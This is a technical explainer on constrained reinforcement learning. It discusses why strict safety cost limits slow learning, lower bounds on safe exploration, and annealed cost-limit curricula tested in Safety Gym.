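Clumsy driving at a cost of 60 has no score, because the formula would take the logarithm of −35. There is then no gradient, so the algorithm can't update the policy. For this reason, *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes interior-point methods for needing either a feasible starting policy, which a designer may not have, or a separate recovery procedure. IPO's tests appear to run into this problem. A random policy in Point-Gather picks up about 0.8 bombs and the limit is 0.1, so training begins where the barrier is undefined. The algorithm Liu and colleagues published has no step for this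 case, but their runs succeeded, so their code presumably handles it.

At d = 0, the barrier is undefined for every policy, including any starting policy. Even a policy that stands still and incurs no cost requires taking the logarithm of zero. A designer who wants no violations must either set a small positive limit or use another method.

If training can start from a feasible policy, a barrier can keep the later policies feasible too. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) does this with a logarithmic barrier, so that training approaches a good policy from inside the limit. However, the easiest feasible policy to supply is often one that does very little, and the agent must then get from there to a good policy without ever crossing the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the barrier, which is undefined outside the feasible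 set, with a penalty that is defined there. This lets the policy explore more freely, but it can be unsafe during training.

### Good policies on the far side of bad ones

Policy-gradient algorithms change the policy in small steps, so they can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. A cost limit can create a local optimum. Standing still and driving skilfully both stay within the limit of d = 25. But if Point has to drive clumsily before it can drive skilfully, every route from one to the other passes through policies that the limit penalises or forbids.

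*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) includes a very small example of this, RiverGrid. The agent crosses a grid of tiles to reach a goal on the other side of a river, and each time step in the river adds 1 to the agent's cost. In one instance, the agent must cross at least five river tiles and the cost limit is 5. The best policy is to walk straight ahead, but both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian failed to find it and settled on staying at the start.

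A rough calculation shows why a limit of five is hard to meet. If the agent sets out in every episode, takes the right action in the river with probability p, and only wastes a time step when it takes a wrong one, the crossing takes 5/p steps on average. An agent that is right 90% of the time has an average cost of 5.6, and one that is right half the time has an average cost of 10. Only an agent that never makes a mistake meets the limit. These algorithms explore by acting partly at random, so the limit in effect rules out exploration in the river.

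RiverGrid is also harder for an untrained agent than the Point example. In Point, clumsy driving earned a reward of 2, so it was still better than staying put under a small penalty weight on cost. If RiverGrid's only reward comes at the goal, an agent that wanders into the river and never gets across earns nothing, so any penalty weight above zero makes wandering worse than staying put. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight falls back to zero while the agent stays at the start, but by then the agent's episodes contain no crossings, so it has no evidence that the river is worth entering.

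Shperberg and colleagues report the two algorithms' final results but not how the algorithms reached them, so this account of the individual steps is an inference. Their evidence that the limit itself was responsible is stronger, because the same algorithms found the crossing when training began with a looser limit that tightened on a schedule. Shperberg and colleagues also built an instance with a limit of one river tile, where the schedule did harm.

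A limit on average cost still leaves a feasible path from bad policies to good ones. Suppose a designer uses a weighted coin toss to choose between standing still and skilled driving. As the chance of driving rises from 0 to 1, the average return and average cost both rise steadily from 0 to 20, so every mixture is feasible at d = 25. The same is true in RiverGrid for mixtures of staying at the start and walking straight across. The agent can't follow this path because it can't mix in a skill it doesn't have yet. The trap therefore comes from the limit combined with the agent's inexperience and small steps. An agent that starts with a demonstration of the good policy, or with a cautious version of it, may avoid the trap entirely.

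*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), describes the problem more generally. They write that under a fixed limit, policies tend to get stuck satisfying the limit but earning little reward, while others get stuck breaking it. They use this claim to motivate their own method, which changes the limit during training, and it is weaker evidence than a test that isolates the cause. RiverGrid comes closer to such a test, but it is a toy problem and shows only that the trap can occur.

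### Rewards that stop after a violation

Some designers enforce safety by ending the episode at the first violation or by giving no reward after it. This can make reward so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. When Point drives clumsily, it spends 60 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, or 6%. Suppose for simplicity that each step carries an independent 6% risk. If the first violation ends the reward, Point collects reward for about 16 steps per episode on average. It gets through its first 100 steps without a violation in only about 0.2% of episodes, so it would almost never be rewarded for reaching a goal that takes 100 steps.

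A skilled agent avoids this problem. If the risk per step falls to 0.1%, Point gets through its first 100 steps about 90% of the time. But an agent needs to see reward to become skilled, and a rule this strict gives reward only to agents that are already skilled. Milosevic and colleagues tested a softer version of this rule, and scarce reward is a plausible reason why their agents earned almost nothing on PointGoal and CarButton at the higher penalty strengths.

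The effect of ending an episode depends on whether the agent was gaining or losing reward at the time. In Liu and colleagues' grid world, a rover crosses a field with holes in it and receives a negative reward for every step. Falling into a hole ends the trip and stops the losses. Unless arriving is rewarded, a rover that doesn't yet know the way could lose less by falling in early than by searching. Liu and colleagues prevent this by separately limiting the probability of a fall.

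### Low return, oscillation and failure to converge

People often use "failed to learn" for several different problems that show up in training curves under a cost limit. In some runs, return is low and steady, in others cost and return swing up and down around the limit, and in others training never settles. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

A local optimum, rewards that stop after a violation, and a multiplier that starts too high or can't come down all usually lead to low, steady return. A long series of recovery steps in CPO can too. The cost curve can help identify the cause. If cost is far below the limit, as it is for the agent that stays on the riverbank, the agent has room to explore that it isn't using. If cost sits at the limit, as on CarButton, the agent is still trying things but gaining little from them. Low return may also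 mean that the limit rules out anything better, so it helps to check whether another algorithm does better. One family of algorithms did in *GUARD*'s robot arm tasks, doing well on both reward and safety where Lagrangian methods struggled to learn to earn reward.

Oscillation comes mainly from the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which reacts late because it adds up past violations. It is still low when the policy first becomes dangerous and still high after the policy has become safe. *CSPO* calls this delay dual lag, and *PPO-EAL* (2026) traces it to multipliers changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised that the update rule is a form of integral control, which responds only to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They dampen the swings by adding terms that respond to the current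 error and its rate of change.

The multiplier's lag can cause trouble even when learning goes well. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a Lagrangian method on their Circle task. Its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. Cost then spiked because running called for a much larger multiplier, which took time to grow. They argue that a large starting multiplier would not reliably have prevented this, since it would have shrunk by the time the robot could run.

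An oscillating agent may still be learning, since it resumes the task each time the penalty falls. But each swing towards caution interrupts its practice, and its final return depends partly on when training stops. CPO is less prone to these swings because it recalculates its penalty at every update. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO's cost quickly settled near the limit.

Some runs become unstable rather than swinging regularly. PPO-Lagrangian follows the gradient of return minus λ times the gradient of cost, so a large λ makes the cost part large and can change the policy drastically in one update. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports this in simulated self-driving cars. After safety violations, λ grew rapidly, the gradients became extremely large and the network that estimates future outcomes became unstable. The result comes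 from a single random seed, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

A barrier method that starts outside the limit can't converge because it has no valid first update. The reason is often less clear when Lagrangian methods fail to converge. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several of them and found that none converged on Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm. Even after considerable tuning, the method by Stooke and colleagues, which adds extra control terms, did not perform significantly differently from TRPO-Lagrangian.

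## Is slower learning under a strict limit unavoidable?

A badly tuned multiplier or an undefined barrier is a fault in one algorithm that another might avoid. But if the limit itself slows learning, no algorithm can fully avoid the slowdown. Theorists distinguish these cases by proving lower bounds, which are amounts of data that every algorithm needs on at least some problems. Most of these proofs cover problems with a finite number of states S and actions A, so they don't apply directly to a robot controlled by a neural network. They also leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how fast the extra data needed for safety grows, but not how much is needed.

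### The price of an exactly compliant policy

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, asked how much data an algorithm needs to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best feasible policy's. Their algorithm can query a simulator about any state and action, and each query returns one randomly drawn next state. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. The numbers of queries are:

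relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here γ is the discount factor, and ζ, the Slater constant, is the limit d minus the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Point can stand still at zero cost, so its ζ equals d.

The relaxed bound is the same as for learning with no limit. The strict bound is higher, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat it in the worst case. Their proof uses a family of problems that differ only slightly, in their transition probabilities. An algorithm that takes too few samples can't distinguish between them, so on some of them it will return a policy that is unsafe or earns too little reward.

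Because ζ is squared, halving the slack quadruples the data needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reaches corresponding bounds for an agent that has no simulator and learns from episodes of H steps. It needs SAH³/ε² episodes in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one, so strictness multiplies the bound by (H/ζ)². For episodes of 1,000 steps and a safest policy that costs nothing, simple arithmetic gives these factors:

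| Limit d (equal to ζ) | Factor (H/ζ)² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 1,600 |
| 12.5 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | no finite bound |

These are worst cases, so they don't predict results for Point. At d = 0, the theory gives no guarantee, but it doesn't prove that learning is impossible. The same dependence on 1/ζ² appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers agents judged on their long-run average reward.

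Slack matters because an algorithm can only estimate what a policy costs. To be sure of meeting the limit d, it has to aim for a slightly stricter limit, d − Δ, where Δ covers the estimation error. The best achievable return is a concave function of the limit, so if returns can't be negative, this loses at most a fraction Δ/ζ of the best return, where ζ is the slack. Suppose the best return is 20 and Δ is 1. With ζ = 25, the algorithm loses at most 0.8. With ζ = 12.5, it could lose 1.6, so it has to halve Δ to keep the maximum loss at 0.8. It must then estimate costs twice as accurately, which takes four times as many samples.

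By the same reasoning, a designer can speed up learning by aiming slightly below the real limit. If the final policy's cost must be at most 25, the designer can aim for 24 and accept an error of up to 1. The policy will still meet the real limit, the relaxed bound will apply, and the lower target will lose at most 4% of the best return. Strictness greatly slows learning only when the designer wants both exact compliance and nearly all of the achievable return.

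All these results apply the limit only to the policy that the algorithm returns. Querying a simulator about a state inside a hazard causes no harm, and the agent that learns from episodes may break the limit during training.

### The price of staying safe while learning

When the limit applies to every policy the agent runs, the designer has to supply a safe policy to start from, which *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) calls the baseline. The baseline may earn very little return, but its cost must be below the limit by some margin m. Theorists measure how much the safety requirement slows learning by using regret, the gap between the best feasible return and the agent's return, summed over K episodes.

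*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm that starts from such a baseline and, with high probability, never runs a policy whose cost exceeds the limit. It overestimates the reward of rarely tried actions, which encourages exploration, but it also overestimates their cost. At first it runs only the baseline. Once it has enough data to confirm that the baseline is safe even at the overestimated cost, it picks the most promising policy whose overestimated cost is within the limit. As data accumulate, the overestimates shrink and more policies qualify. In effect, the agent works under a limit that starts tight and loosens, which is the reverse of annealing.

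The regret of OptPess-LP grows in proportion to √K, as it does for algorithms that break the limit during training, so its average loss per episode still shrinks towards zero. But its regret bound is H/m times theirs. For Point, with standing still as the baseline, H/m is 40 at d = 25 and 1,000 at d = 1.

Choosing at random when to explore can produce a factor of this size. No episode of Point can cost more than 1,000, so if the agent runs any untested policy in one episode out of 40, chosen at random, and stands still in the rest, its average cost can't exceed 25. An algorithm that ignores the limit during training could learn from those episodes alone, but it would need 40 times as many episodes in total. If the designer knows that clumsy driving never costs more than 60 on average, the agent can drive in 25/60 of episodes, which is about as much practice as PPO-Lagrangian gave Point in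 the earlier invented example.

This scheme shows that a limit d on average cost delays learning but does not prevent it, as long as d is above zero and the designer knows a policy with no cost.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also consider a designer who knows that a safe policy with a certain cost exists, but not which policy it is. Their algorithm for this case has a similar regret bound and keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. But cautious episodes offset dangerous ones in this total, so it can be low even after a good deal of early harm. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this offsetting by limiting the average cost at each step and adding up only the excesses. It aims to make their total grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

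### How much of the delay comes from the algorithm

DOPE, an algorithm from Bura and colleagues, runs only the baseline for a number of episodes proportional to S²AH⁴/m², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, and m the margin between the cost limit and the baseline's cost. One test used three states, two actions and six steps per episode, with a limit of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives 4,050 episodes for this tiny problem, and would give 16,200 if the margin were halved.

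A second test compared DOPE with OptCMDP and OptPess-LP. A wireless station had to keep a media player's buffer from running empty while using its fast service for an average of at most five of every ten steps. OptCMDP, which may break the limit while it learns, had the lowest regret but exceeded the limit significantly. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded it. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to the √K rate, but OptPess-LP had not yet explored enough for its regret to slow.

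DOPE and OptPess-LP had the same limit and the same baseline, so the gap between them comes from the algorithms. Bura and colleagues attribute the gap to OptPess-LP's pessimism about cost, which makes it keep choosing the baseline. DOPE offsets its own pessimism by also planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. Bura and colleagues had to implement OptPess-LP themselves, but say they followed its original formulas.

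The gap between DOPE and OptCMDP is harder to close. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that an algorithm that guarantees no violation in any of T episodes must, on some problems, have regret of at least the order of:

√T/ρ + 1/(mρ)

Here ρ, like ζ, is the slack of the safest policy. The second term is a one-time addition for exploring outwards from the baseline. If the baseline is the safest policy, m equals ρ and the term becomes 1/m², so halving the margin m quadruples the term. The proof allows rewards to change adversarially between episodes, so the bound may be too pessimistic for a fixed task such as Point's.

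The paper also cites an earlier lower bound that contains (1 − r_b)/m², where r_b is the baseline's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A more rewarding baseline should therefore reduce the regret from safe exploration. In Bura and colleagues' tests, less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret only slightly.

Large problems show a similar pattern. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) guarantees zero violation when there are too many states to count but a linear function of their features describes them well. Its regret bound has a one-off term that grows with 1/ξ² and a √K term that grows with 1/ξ, where ξ is the safety margin.

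*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) seems to claim the opposite in its title. It studies agents that explore before they have any reward and must later be able to plan for whatever reward they get. The claims may be compatible, because this kind of exploration needs many samples even without a limit. One bound the paper cites for it, H³S²A/ε², is S times as large as the bound for ordinary learning, so safety may add few samples relative to the number already needed.

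### Exploring only where return is possible

Safety Gym resets the agent after every episode, but many physical systems have no such reset. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, can't recover on its own. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require policies to be δ-safe, meaning that an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its starting point with probability at least δ. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute quickly.

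In their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of squares next to those it has visited. In one layout, the agent stands to learn much more by going east, but there is a 20% risk that it couldn't return, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block its way back. With δ = 1, the agent never goes east. More time doesn't help, because no move it is allowed to make would reveal that square's height.

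An agent can sometimes learn whether a move is safe without trying it. In another layout, the agent first rejected a move as unsafe, then saw more of the map from elsewhere and concluded that the move was safe. Strict safety therefore only keeps the agent out of regions whose dangers it can't learn about from a safe place.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured how far it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy:

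| Required probability of return, δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

Relaxing δ from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn 4.7 times as much. With no requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious rover in the table. The results come from a single patch of terrain, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. But where mistakes are permanent, removing a limit can slow learning.

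### Must an agent try everything?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general conflict between learning and survival. Their agent has no resets and no known safe policy, and its environment could be any whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The result applies if the agent is sure to become asymptotically optimal in every such environment, meaning that its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. This is a weak standard, since an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

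Even so, the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times and then gives up on it for good. In another possible environment, everything looks the same up to that point, but an eleventh try would bring maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it never makes the eleventh try and isn't optimal in the second. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of tries.

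If each try of a dangerous action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. In the long run, it is certain either to be destroyed or to lose any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself. Their theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to collect near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

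The theorem covers unlimited time, so it gives no rate of learning, and it includes no cost limit. It mainly helps designers by showing which assumptions lead to disaster, because the conclusion no longer follows if they drop any one of them.

The easiest requirement to drop is usually that the agent succeed in every possible environment. A factory owner, for example, already knows a good deal about the factory where an agent would operate. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists the assumptions that earlier work on safe learning without outside help relied on: a policy known to be safe by some margin, periodic resets, and safety costs that the agent can observe. OptPess-LP and DOPE also make these assumptions.

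A designer can also give up on optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the other might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent rationally stops exploring. It may never find the better reward, much as the cautious agent in the grid world never sees the east.

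The remaining option is for someone else to take the risks. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This works only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid disasters. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) combine a mentor with the ability to transfer knowledge between similar situations. They prove that both regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

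### Dividing the blame

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fail on RiverGrid, the small river-crossing problem, mostly because of the algorithms themselves rather than the limit. At the limit of 5, an agent could try to cross in a small, randomly chosen share of episodes and still comply on average. It would learn slowly, but it would eventually discover what lies across the river. At d = 0, no algorithm could safely try to cross without already knowing a safe route.

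Deep reinforcement learning has another difficulty because policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. In finite problems, DOPE and OptPess-LP avoid this by directly computing the best policy for their current model of the environment. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) shows how to keep policy-gradient steps safe with high probability, provided that the first policy is safe and the agent runs enough episodes before each update. When steps are small, the number of episodes the proof requires per update grows roughly as the inverse square of the policy's distance from the limit. Progress is therefore slowest near the limit, which is often where the best policies are.

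Their method converges only to the neighbourhood of a KKT point, which may be no better than a local optimum. Standing still could be such a point, so even an algorithm that handles the limit correctly might never learn to drive. That failure would come from searching in small steps, not from any lower bound on safe learning.

Loosening the training limit removes only part of the unavoidable slowdown. Once early violations are acceptable, the agent no longer needs a safe baseline, and the lower bound for algorithms that never break the limit no longer applies. Learning a final policy that meets the limit exactly still requires more samples, by a factor of 1/ζ², because Vaswani and colleagues proved this for an algorithm with a simulator, which could already explore without restriction. Allowing the final policy to exceed the limit slightly removes this increase, whether or not the training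 limit changes.

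## How is a limit annealed on a schedule, and what did the tests find?

Shperberg and colleagues ran the most direct test of annealing so far. They defined a learning problem in which early violations are acceptable and compared four ways of tightening the limit. They illustrate the idea with rescue workers, who have about three minutes in freezing water before hypothermia sets in. In training, a worker can practise in warmer water and stay in for fifteen minutes. The trainer can then shorten the time step by step until the worker completes the rescue in three.

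### Two limits instead of one

Shperberg and colleagues call the problem relaxed exploration constrained reinforcement learning. It involves two CMDPs that differ only in their cost limits. The training limit applies for the first B episodes, and the deployment limit, d, applies after that. The training limit can't be lower than d, and in a simulator it can be infinite. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those that meet d.

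If the designer enforces d from the first episode, the agent may get stuck, as it did on the riverbank in RiverGrid. If the designer keeps the loose limit until the end, the agent will probably learn a policy that breaks d. Shperberg and colleagues therefore lower the limit during training. Their method, the Cost-Limit Curriculum (CLiC), changes only the limit, so in principle it works with any CMDP algorithm. They tested it with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

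The best sequence of limits is the one that produces the best final policy, but a designer can only evaluate a sequence by completing a training run with it. Shperberg and colleagues narrow the search to sequences that never rise and end at d. This excludes some options that might work, such as dropping below d temporarily to add a safety margin, or loosening the limit again when the agent stalls.

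### Three fixed schedules

Three of the four versions follow a schedule that the designer sets before training. Let p be the share of training completed, D the training limit at the start and L the limit in force. The formulas, slightly rearranged, are:

linear: L = d + (D − d)(1 − p)

cosine: L = d + (D − d) cos(πp/2)

exponential: L = d + (D − d)(e^(−p) − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−1))

All three start at D and end at d. The table shows how they get from D = 100 to d = 25.

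| Share of training completed | Linear | Cosine | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 81.3 | 94.3 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 78.0 | 53.3 |
| 75% | 43.8 | 53.7 | 37.4 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average over training | 62.5 | 72.7 | 56.4 |

The cosine schedule barely tightens the limit at first and does most of its tightening late in training. In the last tenth of training the limit falls by 11.7, compared with 7.5 for the linear schedule and 4.6 for the exponential one. The exponential schedule stays close to a straight line because its exponent only runs from 0 to −1. If the exponent ran to −5, the limit would already be about 31 halfway through training.

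### Why gradual tightening could help

The failures of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO under a strict limit suggest two reasons why a schedule might work.

In the earlier PPO-Lagrangian example, clumsy driving became worse than standing still once the penalty weight λ passed 0.033, the ratio of its return to its cost. Suppose Point first trains without a limit and learns to drive fast and recklessly, for a return of 25 at a cost of 100. The ratio is now 0.25, so λ can rise more than seven times as high before standing still becomes the better choice.

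But if the designer now drops the limit straight to 25, the excess is 75. At that example's step size of 0.001, λ rises by 0.075 with each update and passes 0.25 on the fourth. Point has four updates to learn to drive carefully before standing still scores higher. If the limit falls gradually and the agent's cost falls with it, the excess stays small and λ grows slowly.

A sudden drop in the limit makes CPO take recovery steps, which ignore reward. If one step can cut cost by at most 5, getting from 100 to 25 takes at least 15 such steps in a row. A linear schedule spread over 9,500 episodes, with 30 episodes per update, lowers the limit by only about 0.24 per update. CPO can usually cut cost by that much and still improve the return.

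These calculations for an invented agent suggest that tightening the limit gradually matters as well as starting with a loose one, but only an experiment that separates the two effects could confirm this.

### Why a fixed schedule can't start at infinity

Each formula adds to d a share of the gap D − d, and this share reaches zero only at the end of training. If D = ∞, any positive share of the gap is infinite, so the limit would stay infinite until the end. The formula would then multiply zero by infinity, which is undefined.

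Starting the schedule at the highest possible cost instead of infinity doesn't help much. In Safety Gym, D = 1,000 permits everything that D = ∞ does, and a linear schedule from 1,000 to 25 stays above 100 for the first 92% of training. PPO trained without a limit on CarButton had a cost of 333 per episode, and the schedule wouldn't restrict an agent like that for the first 68% of training. In a short 2023 paper, Shperberg and colleagues describe episodes under such a loose limit as wasted, because the agent makes no progress towards a policy that meets d.

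Their remedy is to first let the agent run for a few episodes on the training problem and use the cost it incurs as D. This gives a finite number of roughly the right size if an untrained agent's cost is close to a trained agent's, but the two may differ. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, had low costs only until it learned to run. A designer who measured that robot's cost in the first few episodes would set D too low, and the limit would tighten just when the robot needed a looser one.

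A designer can also give the unlimited period a stage of its own. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) takes this route for agents that must reach a final state in minimum time. In stage 1, they learn to reach it with no limit on the states they pass through. From stage 2 to the last stage, s, they must also respect those limits, with a budget for violations in stage j of:

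b = ξ − (j − 2)ξ / (s − 2)

With six stages and ξ = 100, the budgets after stage 1 are 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. Each stage starts from the policies learned in the previous stage. The designer still has to choose ξ, but can choose it after seeing how much cost the unconstrained agents incur.

### A limit that waits for the agent

A fixed schedule also ignores how the agent is doing. The limit keeps falling even if the agent hasn't yet learned a stable policy under the previous one. The fourth version of CLiC, the dynamic version, lowers the limit only when the agent's results have levelled off. It works as follows:

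1. Set the limit to D, which may be infinite, and start counting episodes.
2. After each episode, check whether at least 2W episodes have passed in total and at least W since the count last restarted. W is a window length that the designer chooses.
3. If so, divide the average return of the latest W episodes by that of the W episodes before them. Do the same for cost.
4. If either ratio differs from 1 by more than a set tolerance, the agent is still changing. Leave the limit alone and check again after the next episode.
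5. If both ratios are within the tolerance, treat the policy as converged. If its average cost in the latest window is within the current limit, set a new, lower limit.
6. If the policy has converged but its cost is above the limit, leave the limit alone and add random noise to the policy, so that the agent tries other behaviour.
7. After step 5 or step 6, restart the count.

The new limit in step 5 is:

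L = max(d, C − (C − d) / (B − b))

Here C is the average cost in the latest window, b is the number of episodes so far, and B − b is the number that remain.

Suppose the limit is infinite and, between the two windows, the agent's average return rises from 9.6 to 10 while its average cost falls from 104 to 100. The ratios are 1.04 and 0.96. Shperberg and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.1, so this policy counts as converged. Its cost is within the infinite limit, so the formula applies. The formula starts from the measured cost and never uses the old limit, so its result is finite and the dynamic version can begin with no limit. The 2023 paper described the cut as depending on the gap between the current limit and d, a gap that would have been infinite at the start.

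The dynamic version also measures cost at a better time, once the agent's performance is steady. The remedy for fixed schedules measures it during the first few episodes, when the agent can do almost nothing.

The noise in step 6 is for agents that settle above the limit. Agents did this under the fixed schedules on a RiverGrid map with a limit of one river tile.

The convergence test is rough. An agent whose return grows by 9% from each window to the next would pass every time, although its return would double in about eight windows. An agent that earns almost nothing could fail, because if its average return moves from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5 and the policy counts as unstable. On hard tasks, this could keep the limit high for a long time.

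### Does the printed rule reach the target?

The formula for the new limit seems to lower it too slowly. With a measured cost of 100, a target of 25 and 1,000 episodes left, the cut is 75/1,000, or 0.075, and the new limit is 99.925. If the limit were cut this way after every episode and the agent's cost always matched it, the limit would fall in a straight line and reach 25 on time. But the count in step 2 allows a cut at most once every W episodes. With W = 50, the limit can be cut only 20 times in the remaining 1,000 episodes, and the same agent would finish training with a limit of about 95.

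Dividing the gap by the number of remaining windows would fix this. Each of the 20 cuts would then be 3.75, for a total of 75. This would also match the 2023 paper, which describes a linear reduction based on the remaining gap and the remaining episodes.

Yet the printed rule can move faster than this calculation suggests, because it sets the new limit from the agent's measured cost. If the limit is 99.9 and the agent averages 92 in the next window, the limit drops to just under 92 and never goes back up. Costs under PPO-Lagrangian tend to swing around the limit, and each low swing that passes the convergence test would lower the limit again. If cost fell by 10% per window, the most the test allows, the limit would get from 100 to 25 in 14 windows. As printed, the rule mostly follows the agent's cost down, so its speed could vary widely.

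The reported results suggest that the limit did come down at a reasonable pace. Shperberg and colleagues write that the dynamic version incurred about as much extra cost in training as the linear schedule did, whereas an agent whose limit stayed near its starting value would have incurred far more. Either the downward swings accounted for most of the decrease or the program divides the gap differently from the printed formula. The paper's plots of the limits in each run bear on this question, and the code is public on Shperberg's GitHub account, Shperb. Anyone reusing the method would do better to work from the code, particularly since the paper's text gives neither W nor the amount of noise.

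The uncertainty doesn't undermine the experiment's results, which depend on the program that ran, but it makes it harder to say what they are evidence for. Lowering the limit at a set pace, so that the agent has to become safer to keep up, is a different method from lowering it whenever the agent happens to behave safely for a while.

### The Safety Gym experiment

Shperberg and colleagues tested all four versions with Safety Gym's Car robot on its Goal, Button and Push tasks. They chose level 2, where strict limits had reduced PPO-Lagrangian's performance most in the 2019 benchmark. Each run lasted 10 million steps. The curriculum applied for the first 9.5 million, and the agent had to meet the deployment limit for the last 500,000. The baselines, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, trained under the deployment limit throughout. They ran every combination of task, algorithm and version with five random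 seeds.

The table gives the range of improvement in return across the three tasks.

| Version | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO | Extra cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% | lowest |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% | second lowest of the fixed schedules |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% | highest of the fixed schedules |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% | about the same as linear |

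The dynamic version had the highest return on every task. Among the fixed schedules, the linear one was best on two tasks and the cosine one on the third. The extra cost rose with a schedule's average limit, which was lowest for the exponential version and highest for the cosine version. Return didn't follow the same order, so a looser average limit didn't always produce a better policy.

All versions trained for the same number of steps. This made the comparison harder for annealing, because the annealed agents spent most of their steps under limits other than the final one. They still finished ahead of agents that trained under the final limit throughout.

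The direction of the result is unlikely to be due to luck, even with only five seeds. The three tasks and two algorithms give six comparisons of a baseline with four annealed versions, and the baseline came last in all six. If annealing made no difference and each of the five was equally likely to come last, this would happen about once in 15,600 experiments. In the earlier 2023 test, which covered only CPO on the Button task, every annealed version also beat the baseline, and the dynamic one did best. However, five seeds are too few to say much about the size of the gains or about small differences between schedules, such as the 3% at the bottom of the exponential range.

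Only the gains over PPO-Lagrangian are evidence that a schedule helps an agent find a good policy within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian met the deployment limit both with and without annealing. CPO often exceeded the limit, and its annealed versions exceeded it by similar amounts, so the gains over CPO show only that a schedule can lead to higher return at a similar cost.

### How much is 900%?

A gain of 900% means ten times the return, but the absolute improvement may be small. PPO-Lagrangian had learned very little at level 2 in the 2019 benchmark, and when the starting return is close to zero, even a small improvement is a large percentage gain.

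To give a sense of scale, PPO-Lagrangian's return on CarButton was 0.5 in *CSPO*'s comparison. A 40% gain would raise it to 0.7, which is still almost nothing, and a 900% gain would raise it to 5, less than a third of the 16.8 that PPO reached without a limit.

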